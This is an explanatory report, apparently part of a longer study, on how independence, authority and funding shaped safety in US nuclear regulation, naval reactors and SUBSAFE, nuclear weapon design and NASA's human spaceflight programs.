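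Having a separate research office did not guarantee the NRC a large budget for safety research. The National Academies put that budget at about $108 million for fiscal 1986, slightly more than half of what the Department of Energy planned to spend on civilian nuclear research and development. Adjusted for consumer prices, this was about two-thirds more than the $23 million of 1970 but roughly the same as the $30 million of 1965, when the country had only a handful of commercial reactors. The budget was also falling, and the National Academies noted plans to close every large American facility for experiments on current commercial reactors. LOFT had run its last test in 1985.

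Critics of the NRC say that a regulator with no responsibility for producing electricity has little reason to care about the cost of its rules. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes industry complaints in the 1990s that rigid requirements distracted plants from the most important risks. Congress pressed for more flexibility, and in 2000 the NRC adopted an oversight system based more on measured performance and risk.

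American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978. This seems to support the critics, but separation can't be the whole explanation, because utilities had complained just as bitterly about licensing under the AEC. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists blames cheap natural gas and a lack of financing more than regulation. In the early 2000s, Congress increased the NRC's budget by two-thirds to handle an expected surge in applications, but the surge did not happen.

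### The NRC's independence since 2025

The 1974 separation still exists in law but has become much weaker in practice. In February 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which led to White House review of the NRC's rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). In May, he signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on reactor applications within 18 months. In June, he fired Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners.

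Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that a legal adviser from the Department of Energy sits on the committee steering the changes, although the department's job is to promote nuclear power. Three NRC officials told him that the agency now makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. In 2025, the NRC's chairman told senators that the adviser had talked about the agency more or less rubber-stamping reactors that other departments had approved. The chairman said he had objected, but another person familiar with the meeting disputed his account.

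In June 2026, the Supreme Court removed another protection by ruling 6–3 that a president may dismiss the heads of multimember agencies without cause (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but the dissenting justices named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. In July, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (Patteson, 2026) described a bill that would limit the outside reviews of new reactors that the advisory committee has done since the 1950s.

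Some of the changes have support beyond the administration. Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this need not be a problem. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, senators endorsed more efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had considered the combined effect of revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents at once. One proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable.

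Nobody can yet tell whether these changes have made reactors less safe, because serious accidents are rare and the rules are still changing. The changes haven't always made the NRC faster. Its commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but the draft went to the White House in July and was still there in February 2026. The NRC had also lost more than 10 percent of its staff while applications were increasing.

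### The Navy's reactors

The Navy's reactor program has had a dual mandate from the start, and by the Navy's count its reactors have operated for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The AEC's troubles, by contrast, suggest that a dual mandate is bad for safety. Rickover, who ran the Navy's program from 1949 to 1982, held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, so he could request a reactor as a naval officer and approve it as an AEC official. His organization, Naval Reactors, controlled the design of the reactors, supervised the manufacturers, trained the crews and decided whether each reactor was safe to run.

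The AEC thought highly enough of Rickover's group to give it the job of building the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) calls this choice the quickest and surest way to build such a plant. But military programs did not guarantee safety. In January 1961, the Army's small SL-1 reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand.

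Most naval officers changed jobs every two or three years, so they had often moved on before anyone discovered their mistakes. Rickover stayed in his job for more than three decades and had to deal with the results of his early decisions. When he retired, President Reagan set an eight-year term for his successors, and Congress later wrote it into law.

He also kept technical decisions in his own organization. His engineers checked the contractors' calculations, and his representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him. This gave him the authority to turn down a promising technology. The submarine *Seawolf* went to sea in 1957 with a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which could produce hotter steam than a water-cooled reactor. After leaks in the steam system, Rickover had the reactor replaced with a water-cooled one like the one in the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*.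 The AEC, by contrast, kept sodium-cooled breeders as its priority through the 1960s.

Rickover wanted one identifiable person to be responsible for each important decision. He interviewed every officer who applied to the program. He also went on the first sea trials of nearly every nuclear submarine, so he would probably have been aboard if a reactor had failed on its first voyage.

The crews had an even greater stake in the design. About a hundred people lived for weeks at a time within a few hundred feet of the reactor, so they would be the first to suffer from poor shielding. A submarine that loses power deep underwater may also be unable to return to the surface. Much of the engineering that made a reactor reliable enough for combat therefore also kept the crew safe, whereas extra safety equipment at a civilian plant often looked like an expense with no return.

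It is hard to know which of these features mattered most, because Rickover introduced them together. It also helped that naval reactors were much smaller than commercial ones and that the Navy didn't have to compete with coal on price. The AEC's advisory committee and later the NRC reviewed the program's designs from outside, though only as advisers. Rickover's methods could do harm in other settings, as Shaw's quality rules did when they delayed LOFT.

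### *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

Rickover's authority covered the reactor but not the rest of the submarine. On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably burst in the engine room. Seawater then damaged electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines.

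Some analysts believe an electrical failure shut down the reactor before any flooding began. In either case, the crew needed power quickly, and the standard procedure for restarting the reactor was slow. It protected the reactor but put the ship at risk. Naval Reactors later introduced a faster procedure.

The Navy already had a warning about the joints. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14 percent were substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were substandard when *Thresher* went to sea.

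Later in 1963, the Navy created a program called SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and those that bring it back to the surface after flooding. The builder must provide "objective quality evidence," such as a measurement or a test result, that each part meets its specification. The Navy certifies the submarine before its first sea trials, and workers who later open a certified system must document the repair. Auditors check the paperwork and the shipyards.

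SUBSAFE also divides authority. A program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a separate technical authority sets the standards, and a safety and quality office checks that everyone follows them. In her later book *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson explains that the program manager may choose only among designs that the technical authority has already accepted, so a manager who is behind schedule can't approve a substandard joint.

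The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost one since, *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. *Scorpion* did not have full SUBSAFE certification because the Navy had postponed some of the work to get it back to sea sooner. Nobody has established why it sank, so the missing work may not have caused the sinking. Some of the improvement since 1963 must come from better submarines, because many of the boats lost earlier were primitive. Still, the record was good enough that NASA later studied the Navy's methods.

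SUBSAFE depends on honest records. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for more than 200 batches of steel, much of it for submarine hulls. The Navy's auditors had the required evidence for the steel, but some of it was false.

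## Safety as a numerical requirement in nuclear weapon design

SUBSAFE required evidence that each part of a submarine met its specification. In 1968, the Department of Defense went further for nuclear weapons by setting a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear explosion. Engineers could then show that particular weapons in service did not meet the standard, but the government did not begin modifying them until 1984.

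### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on the president's order and never otherwise. These requirements conflict because a switch that blocks a stray signal may also block a real one. If the firing circuit has two safety switches, and each fails to close once in 1,000 attempts, about two weapons in every 1,000 will fail when ordered to detonate (1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.002).

The armed services and the weapon designers weighed safety and readiness differently. *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl et al., 1983) describes a March 1953 agreement under which the AEC developed and produced weapons to Department of Defense specifications. The services wanted light, powerful weapons that were ready to fire, because a late or failed attack could lose a war. Engineers at the AEC's laboratories often spent their whole careers on these weapons, so they were more likely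 to have to answer for an old flaw than officers who rotated between posts.

The laboratories also had deadlines. William Stevens ran the safety department at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the weapons' non-nuclear parts. In his history of that work, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), he recalls that staff treated delivery dates as absolute and, to his knowledge, never missed one. In the mid-1960s, the Sandia engineer Tom Brumleve wrote a memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety," pointing out that Sandia had far more people assessing whether weapons would work than whether they were safe. Managers withdrew the memo and kept a single copy on file. Stevens thought it ignored Sandia's achievements, but he doesn't dispute its comparison of staff numbers.

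### Goldsboro and the coded switch

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One came down by parachute with little damage, while the other fell free and broke apart on impact. Neither exploded. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, concluded in a 1969 memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

Sandia had already designed a modification to make the bombs respond more safely, and kits were on their way to the Air Force, but nobody had installed them in these two bombs. After the accident, the Air Force took all bombs of that type off deployment until it had modified them. Stevens writes that, as far as he knew, no procedure existed for checking whether safety modifications reached the weapons on time.

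In a less famous incident in 1962, a loose nut defeated the safety switches on four bombs. Crews unloading the bombs from an aircraft at an overseas base found the switches in the armed position. After seven months, a Sandia investigator traced the cause to a junction box, where the nut had connected an obsolete heating circuit to an arming line.

Permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, came from a different concern, unauthorized use. In December 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases and worried about who really controlled the American weapons there. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who traveled with them, realized that a coded switch Sandia had developed for safety could also prevent unauthorized use. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for all American nuclear weapons supporting NATO, and the AEC received an extra $23 million for the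 work. Many officers resented the locks, and the services insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link.

A permissive action link is mainly a security device, since it blocks a person without the code but may not protect against a fire. Sandia kept it separate from the safety switches because the two needed to close at different times. Crews would want to unlock a weapon soon after receiving authorization, so that it was ready for use. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target.

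### Palomares and Thule

In January 1966, a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft during refueling near Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the B-52's four hydrogen bombs detonated on impact and scattered plutonium. Workers shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. In January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and the conventional explosive in its four bombs detonated and contaminated the ice. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion.

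The Air Force had kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. It cut back these flights after Palomares and ended them after Thule. Stevens says the first cut was supposedly due to rising costs and the growing role of missiles, which had made the flights less important. The flights' declining military value therefore made this safety improvement easier to accept.

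The Palomares accident also prompted an Air Force committee under Edward Teller to recommend a mechanical device inside the bomb to prevent a nuclear explosion. The plutonium scattered there gave designers another reason to look for an explosive that would not detonate in a crash.

### One in a million

In most nuclear weapons, conventional explosive surrounds a plutonium core and must compress it evenly to produce a full nuclear explosion. A crash or a bullet may set off the explosive at one point, which squeezes the core unevenly. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation is extremely unlikely to release more than a trace of nuclear energy.

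Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee, set numerical limits in two letters in March and April 1968. The limits for premature detonation are known as the Walske criteria. They and the one-point requirement apply in different conditions:

| Condition | Event to prevent | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive detonates at any one point | Nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in 1 million |
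| Normal storage and operation before launch | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 billion per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environment before launch, such as a fire or crash | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 million per weapon per accident |

The words "any one point" required designers to assume that the explosive had already detonated at the worst point, so they could no longer count the low probability of an accident starting there. According to Stevens, experts had estimated that a detonation at one particular point had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. Multiplying this by the chance that an accident would start there, perhaps another 1 in 1,000, gave the required one in a million.

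Walske also wanted to remove an ambiguity in the older requirement, which limited the chance of premature detonation to one in a million without making clear what the limit applied to. If it meant per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons would have a combined risk of about 1 in 100, which no politician could defend. Under the new limit of one in a billion per weapon in normal conditions, the combined risk would be about 1 in 100,000. These discussions had begun in 1967, so the Thule accident could not have started them, although it happened less than two months before the first letter.

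The limit for accidents depends on how many weapons are in accidents, not on how many are in storage. Suppose the United States has 30,000 weapons and suffers 50 serious accidents over several decades, each involving four weapons like those at Palomares and Thule. That makes 200 exposures:

**chance of at least one nuclear detonation = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000**

If the risk is actually 1 in 1,000 per accident, the same 200 accidents carry a combined risk of about 18 percent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). The criterion puts no limit on the number of accidents, so a government could meet it and still increase the danger by flying more armed bombers. Ending the airborne alerts reduced the opportunities for an accident without changing the bombs.

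### Strong links and weak links

Engineers cannot crash a million bombs to see whether one explodes, so Sandia needed a design whose safety they could establish from the behavior of a few parts. In 1968, it gave Stevens a new department with a staff of about six and two years of funding. As he understood the deal, Sandia would disband the group unless it improved safety by orders of magnitude.

The group studied what happened to weapon parts in severe accidents, including fires and electrical faults, and concluded that nobody could reliably predict how older weapons would behave. Harold Smith, a physicist who advised the Air Force, disagreed. He expected short circuits to disable a damaged weapon, which would be a problem of reliability, not safety. Stevens called this view incredibly naive.

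By 1972, Sandia had developed a system called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. A barrier surrounds the parts that fire the weapon and keeps out stray electricity. Switches called strong links guard the openings. One closes only after receiving a specific pattern of signals, which a fire or a loose wire is very unlikely to produce. Older switches operated on a steady 28-volt current, which such an accident could produce more easily. The other strong link responds to motion that matches the weapon's intended flight. The system also includes a weak link, designed to fail before the strong links do.

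A panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell explained the arithmetic in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). Tests and analysis gave engineers confidence that one strong link would fail to isolate the weapon in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents. Two independent links therefore met the criterion:

**1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000**

The calculation fails if one event can defeat both links. The panel warned that nobody could physically confirm a one-in-a-million risk for every possible accident. It also reported that, for some warheads in service, new three-dimensional computer models had shown accidental nuclear detonation to be more likely than experts had believed. The one-in-a-million figure was useful for comparing designs but less certain than it looked.

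### The Fowler letter

The new system first entered service in 1977, on a version of the B61 bomb. Older bombs were still on aircraft kept ready for immediate takeoff, where a fire or a collision on the runway could damage them. Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, wanted to modify or retire them.

Peurifoy first had to persuade his own laboratory. At a meeting in February 1974, two Sandia vice presidents argued that recommending the changes would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect. They also said new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and the money should go to more advanced research. Their view prevailed. Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, then took the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who directed the AEC's weapons work, but Graves did not act on it.

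On November 15, 1974, Fowler put the warning in a letter to Graves. He recommended retiring or modifying seven types of air-delivered weapon over the next decade and replacing four others. Until then, he wanted the government to keep these weapons on alert only for missions that were "absolutely required for national security reasons."

Stevens describes the response as mostly delay through requests for more studies. A joint review in 1975 and 1976 examined the whole stockpile. Richard Brodie, a retired Air Force colonel at Sandia, then scheduled modifications and replacements to fit the planned capacity of the weapon factories. In March 1979, the Department of Defense endorsed the goal but said it preferred to replace old weapons. It would consider modifications only if they did not interfere with the production of new weapons. It accepted two of the proposed programs, asked for more study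 of ten other weapon systems and excluded 17. In April 1980, Sandia's president told Congress that the budget did not include the money requested for the improvements.

Safety upgrades to old bombs therefore competed for money and factory time mainly with the next generation of weapons. The Drell panel called the new electrical safety system relatively simple and inexpensive, though fitting it to old bombs also meant taking them out of service and opening them up. The panel cited estimates that cleaning up plutonium scattered from one typical weapon in an accident would cost at least half a billion dollars.

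In September 1980, two accidents in the same week showed the danger Fowler had worried about. An armed B-52 on alert caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and burned for about three hours while the wind kept the flames away from its weapons. Days later, a maintenance worker at a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket that punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded hours later, killing one airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

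These accidents drew more attention to the problem and led to a briefing for the Air Force inspector general, Howard Leaf, who got firefighting improved at bomber bases. But the modifications did not begin for more than three years. A presidential commission later found it distressing that the government had known in 1973 how to improve the weapons but had not started until 1984.

### What the number did for funding

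Walske's criteria came with no funding. In his March 1968 letter, he wrote that, from informal talks with the AEC and its laboratories, he understood the new standards would not increase the time or cost of developing weapons. This probably made the standards easier to adopt, but it provided no budget or deadline for weapons already in service.

Permissive action links were much easier to get adopted. They went from a congressional visit to a presidential order with $23 million in funding in 18 months. The cases are not perfectly comparable, because members of Congress were pressing for control over weapons on foreign soil and Sandia already had a suitable switch. But the comparison suggests that a presidential order and a separate appropriation did more to change deployed weapons than a precise safety requirement did.

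The numerical requirement helped Sandia argue its case. Designers applied it to new weapons, and reviewers could use it to rank old ones, so officials had to explain why they were keeping weapons that did not meet it. Without it, officials could have answered that no American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

Even a weapon that met the standard could become less safe in use. The Air Force planned to carry the improved B61 on old F-4 fighters that could not send the coded signal to one of the bomb's strong links. Sandia had to add a switch that bypassed this link, and the Air Force chose to set it when crews loaded the bomb, which left the link bypassed whenever the aircraft was on alert. Sandia objected that electrical faults had recently occurred on F-4s, including one that operated a safety component in a bomb. A review of the plan in West Germany recommended approval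 anyway.

### The case for delay

Some reasons for delay were legitimate. In an arms race, factory time spent on old bombs delayed their replacements, which might be both safer and more useful. Livermore, the rival weapons laboratory, complained that Sandia's system was making new weapons too expensive, and the government canceled the B77 bomb in 1977 because of its cost. Later reviews attributed the high cost to the bomb's many new technologies, not only to its safety system.

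Weight was a more serious objection to insensitive high explosive, which entered the stockpile in 1979. Conventional explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles per hour, while insensitive explosive can withstand impacts up to about 1,200. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it, and the larger amount would not fit easily into a nuclear artillery shell six or eight inches wide.

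In 1983, the Navy faced this choice with the W88, a warhead for its Trident II submarine missile. According to the Drell panel, using insensitive explosive would have meant a modest cut in each warhead's yield, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. The Navy kept the conventional explosive. Officials thought insensitive explosive would add little safety because the missiles spent their time on submarines or at isolated bases. The panel was less confident, partly because the warheads sat around a rocket motor that could detonate in a loading accident.

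Limits on nuclear testing were another reason not to change the explosive. Changing it alters how the plutonium compresses, so designers would want a nuclear test to confirm that the weapon still worked, and the United States has not conducted one since 1992. The limits were a weaker reason to delay the changes Fowler wanted, since most of those were electrical and engineers could test them without a nuclear explosion.

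In *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995), the Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes nuclear weapons, argued that a dollar spent on weapon safety upgrades bought far less safety than a dollar spent on other federal safety programs. It noted that no nuclear weapon was known to have injured anyone in an accident, with the possible exception of cleanup crews. This is a reasonable challenge to expensive upgrades, but the calculation depends on the probability of a nuclear explosion in a city or at a base, which nobody can verify.

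### The Drell panel

The dispute became public over the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. Its warhead lacked the modern electrical safety system, and experts had raised concerns about it since 1974. Sandia raised the concerns again in 1988 and got little response. In May 1990, *The Washington Post* reported that the weapon was still on alert despite the laboratory directors' concerns. The next month, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles off the alert bombers, and in December he made the order permanent.

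Taking the missiles off the aircraft required no new technology, and keeping them on alert had become less valuable because the Cold War was ending. The government had dealt much faster with a serious fault in its nuclear artillery shells, and the Drell panel called that response exemplary.

When the panel reported in December 1990, only 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had the modern electrical system and 25 percent had insensitive explosive. The panel found that Cold War programs had put yield, payload and range ahead of safety. It recommended fitting the electrical system to every weapon and using insensitive explosive in all bombs and missiles carried by aircraft.

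The panel also wanted to change who made the decisions. Safety review groups consisted mostly of people who worked for the service that would use the weapon, so objecting could hurt their careers. The panel proposed "red teams" of experts from outside each design team, who could take disputes directly to the secretaries of defense and energy. It wanted the service or laboratory to prove that a weapon was safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence of danger. The Energy Department's top weapons official was supposed to balance the military's view, but the post had been vacant or held by an acting official for more than three years.

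### Sharing safety devices with rivals

An accidental or unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed Americans, so the United States had a reason to make Soviet weapons safer. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, gave a public speech in Michigan that explained the idea of permissive action links without revealing their design. He did so partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar.

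Later decisions about sharing safety technology were harder. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that the complexity of the technology matters to these decisions, as well as relations between the governments. A general description may be enough to share a simple lock, but a modern system is built deep into the weapon. Useful help then requires experts from both countries to work together closely, and each side risks revealing how its weapons work.

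American and Russian laboratories cooperated on nuclear safety and security in the 1990s. But the Clinton administration declined a Chinese request for help with the locks known as permissive action links, and after 2001 the United States helped Pakistan protect its arsenal without providing American locks. A recipient may also fear that a foreign lock contains a hidden way to disable its weapons. The military objection to sharing is that a rival with better locks might feel able to keep more weapons ready to fire.

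### Safety in current warheads

Warhead modernization now lets designers add safety features that the government declined to fit to older weapons. The W87-1, which the Energy Department is developing for the new Sentinel missile, will use insensitive explosive in place of the conventional explosive in the warhead it replaces. The need to replace aging parts and arm a new missile helps justify the program's cost, so the safety improvement does not need its own budget.

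The Navy's W88 shows the limits of this approach. When the Energy Department refurbished the warhead, it installed new electronics and replaced the aging conventional explosive with fresh explosive of the same kind. The first refurbished unit was ready in 2021, 31 years after the Drell panel asked whether the country should redesign the weapon.

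## Safety spending before and after accidents in spaceflight

In 1968, when the Defense Department set numerical safety limits for nuclear weapons, NASA was preparing to send astronauts to the Moon and had largely not calculated their chances of coming back. It relied on backup equipment, testing and inspection, and paid for most of this through its engineering budget. Congress ordered separate safety offices only after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA expanded its safety staff after the next fatal accident, in 1986, and was looking for savings again within five years.

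### How Apollo bought reliability

The designers of the Apollo spacecraft followed the rule that one failure should not kill anyone or end the mission, and a second failure in the same system should not stop the crew from getting home. They did this mostly by duplicating equipment. The spacecraft had three fuel cells to make electricity, for example, and could return to Earth on one.

Some parts were too heavy to duplicate. The engine that lifted astronauts off the Moon had no backup, so its designers kept it as simple as they could. Its two propellants ignited on contact and gas pressure fed them into the engine, so it needed no ignition system or pumps. For the launch from Earth, a small rocket on a tower above the capsule could pull the crew away from a failing booster, though no Apollo crew ever had to use it.

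Ground testing was another large expense. The main engines of the Saturn V Moon rocket tended to burn unevenly, and the resulting pressure waves could destroy an engine in a fraction of a second. Engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale firings while they corrected this, and set off small bombs inside running engines to check that the waves died away. Partly because of such tests, NASA felt able to save time by launching the complete Saturn V only twice before putting astronauts on the third one.

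Apollo's published costs don't separate safety work from the rest. Stine lists $6.4 billion for the Saturn V, $3.7 billion for the main spacecraft, $2.2 billion for the lunar module and $1.6 billion for flight operations. Together these make up $13.9 billion of the $19.4 billion total. If a tenth of that $13.9 billion went mainly to protecting the crew, safety's share of Apollo's total cost was about 7 percent (1.39 ÷ 19.4). If a third did, it was about 24 percent.

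Choosing what fraction of spending to assign to safety would be difficult. In April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and the crew survived by using the lunar module's oxygen, power and engine. NASA had bought the module to land on the Moon, so an accountant would have counted its whole cost as capability spending.

A headcount of safety staff would be even more misleading. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA had a headquarters office for reliability and quality in the early 1960s, but the human spaceflight program paid for it, and it had disappeared from the organization charts by 1963. For the next few years, contractors and project offices handled safety, yet NASA had a reputation for the best safety engineering in the world.

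### Why NASA avoided numerical risk estimates

NASA set numerical goals for Apollo, including a 99.9 percent chance that the crew would survive each mission, but soon gave up trying to prove it had met them. By a widely repeated account, General Electric calculated that the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them back was below 5 percent. NASA's administrator then stopped the work because he feared the number would do great harm if it became public.

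Such numbers were also hard to trust for technical reasons. Apollo carried astronauts on only 11 flights. If the real risk of losing a crew had been 1 in 20 per flight, the program would still have had a 57 percent chance of finishing without a loss in flight (0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57), so its record can't confirm the goal of 1 in 1,000. NASA also argued that earlier data no longer applied because it redesigned parts after they failed. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) noted that NASA was inconsistent about this, since it added up the running time of the Space Shuttle's engines to estimate how long they would last, even after replacing major components such as the turbopumps.

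NASA engineers listed the ways each part could fail and rated the worst result, but they did not estimate probabilities. They rated a part Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and 1R if it had a backup that would also have to fail. By 1986, the Shuttle had 748 items rated 1 and 1,621 rated 1R. The House committee approved of the method but objected that these 2,369 items did not pose equal threats. Without estimating probabilities, NASA could not tell which of them most needed its money.

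### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad when fire broke out in their capsule. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The hatch opened inward, and pressure from the fire held it shut. NASA had not classified the test as hazardous because the rocket was unfueled, so no rescue team was standing by.

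The launch was less than four weeks away, and the capsule had long been behind schedule. Major General Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo, had complained to the manufacturer, North American Aviation, in December 1965 about late deliveries, rising costs and poor workmanship. The company delivered the capsule in August 1966 with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and engineers later ordered 623 more. The investigators concluded that NASA and the company had concentrated on the difficult problems of space travel and neglected more ordinary questions of crew safety.

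NASA removed most of the flammable material, designed a hatch that opened outward in seconds and put a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in the cabin on the launch pad. The first Apollo crew flew in October 1968, about 20 months later than planned. The delay set the program back less than it might have because the lunar module was also late, and NASA still met President Kennedy's deadline to land on the Moon by the end of the decade. Apollo's spending had already peaked at $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, according to Stine, so NASA made these changes while the program's annual budget was falling.

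Congress responded by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of up to nine experts who advise NASA's administrator. It also told NASA to set up safety and reliability offices at headquarters and at the centers that ran human spaceflight. According to the Columbia board, the funding of these offices depended on the programs they were supposed to oversee.

### Safety staff before *Challenger*

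The Space Shuttle first flew in 1981, and NASA declared it operational the next year, after four test flights. Managers apparently thought routine flights would need less safety work. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), chaired by William Rogers, called this reasoning faulty because more flights meant more hardware to track and more faults to explain.

By 1986, the chief engineer's office at NASA headquarters, which was responsible for safety across the agency, had 20 people. One spent 25 percent of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10 percent. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the Shuttle's rockets, was losing safety and quality staff while the number of flights rose. Marshall's head of quality reported to the director of engineering, whose department was developing the hardware.

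Senator Al Gore said in 1986 that NASA had cut its quality-control staff by about 70 percent since 1970. The agency as a whole had shrunk by roughly 30 percent over the same period. The House committee wrote only that safety and quality staff at headquarters and Marshall "may" have suffered a disproportionate cut.

Other protections disappeared. A crew safety panel that had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 stopped functioning around 1980. In 1983, the Shuttle program stopped requiring Marshall and the other centers to report most safety problems and trends to the program's managers in Houston. The safety director in Houston had proposed the change to reduce paperwork.

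The failure that destroyed *Challenger* had been developing for two years. The Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. On the first nine flights, engineers found only one case of damage or leakage at these joints. More than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth had some. The likely cause was that Marshall had raised the pressure of its leak test. The higher-pressure air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, which let hot gas reach them. Nobody had plotted the trend, though Marshall's own head of quality later said that the data "just jumps off the page at you."

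On January 28, 1986, after a freezing night, hot gas escaped through a joint in *Challenger*'s right booster. The Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

The two Challenger investigations disagreed about how much more safety staff would have helped. The Rogers Commission thought that an effective safety organization might have prevented the accident. The House committee replied that information about the booster joints had already reached every level of Shuttle management. It mainly blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. They had chosen to keep flying during a 27-month program to correct the joint. The committee's argument is persuasive about the final decision. More analysts would have made the danger clearer, but they would have needed the authority to stop the flights.

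Both investigations blamed pressure to fly more often. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year and had never managed more than nine. The House committee also held Congress and the White House responsible, because they had wanted the Shuttle to carry most of the Western world's satellites at a competitive price.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000.

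| Estimated risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |

Managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, which meant that NASA could launch one every day for about 274 years and expect to lose only one. NASA actually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. A manager who believed the 1 in 100,000 figure had little reason to pay for more inspectors. Feynman also objected to treating earlier successful flights as proof that damaged O-rings were safe. The designers had not expected any damage, so when it appeared, it meant that they didn't understand the joint.

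### The recovery and who paid for it

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programs, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986, and the office's head reported to the administrator. NASA expected its civil service workforce in safety and quality to grow by about 24 percent in 1987 and about 35 percent in 1988, or by about two-thirds over the two years if the second increase came on top of the first. The Shuttle did not fly again until September 1988, after a redesign of the booster joint. A White House committee later put the cost of the recovery at $12 billion, including a replacement orbiter.

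GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990) reported that NASA planned to spend over $500 million that year on safety, reliability and quality, or about 4 percent of its $12.3 billion research and development budget. Most of the money went to contractors to check their own products. The safety offices at NASA's centers, which checked the contractors and the projects, had about $124 million, or 1 percent of the research and development budget.

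More than 90 percent of that $124 million came from the project offices whose work the safety staff oversaw, or from those offices' superiors at headquarters. Other sources provided at most about $12 million, or 0.1 percent of the research and development budget. At Marshall, the new safety office at headquarters provided $1.1 million of the $13.4 million budget and reserved it for specific tasks. The safety director at the Johnson Space Center in Houston wrote that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity." Safety officials there said that the space station project had given them far too little money and then refused their request for more.

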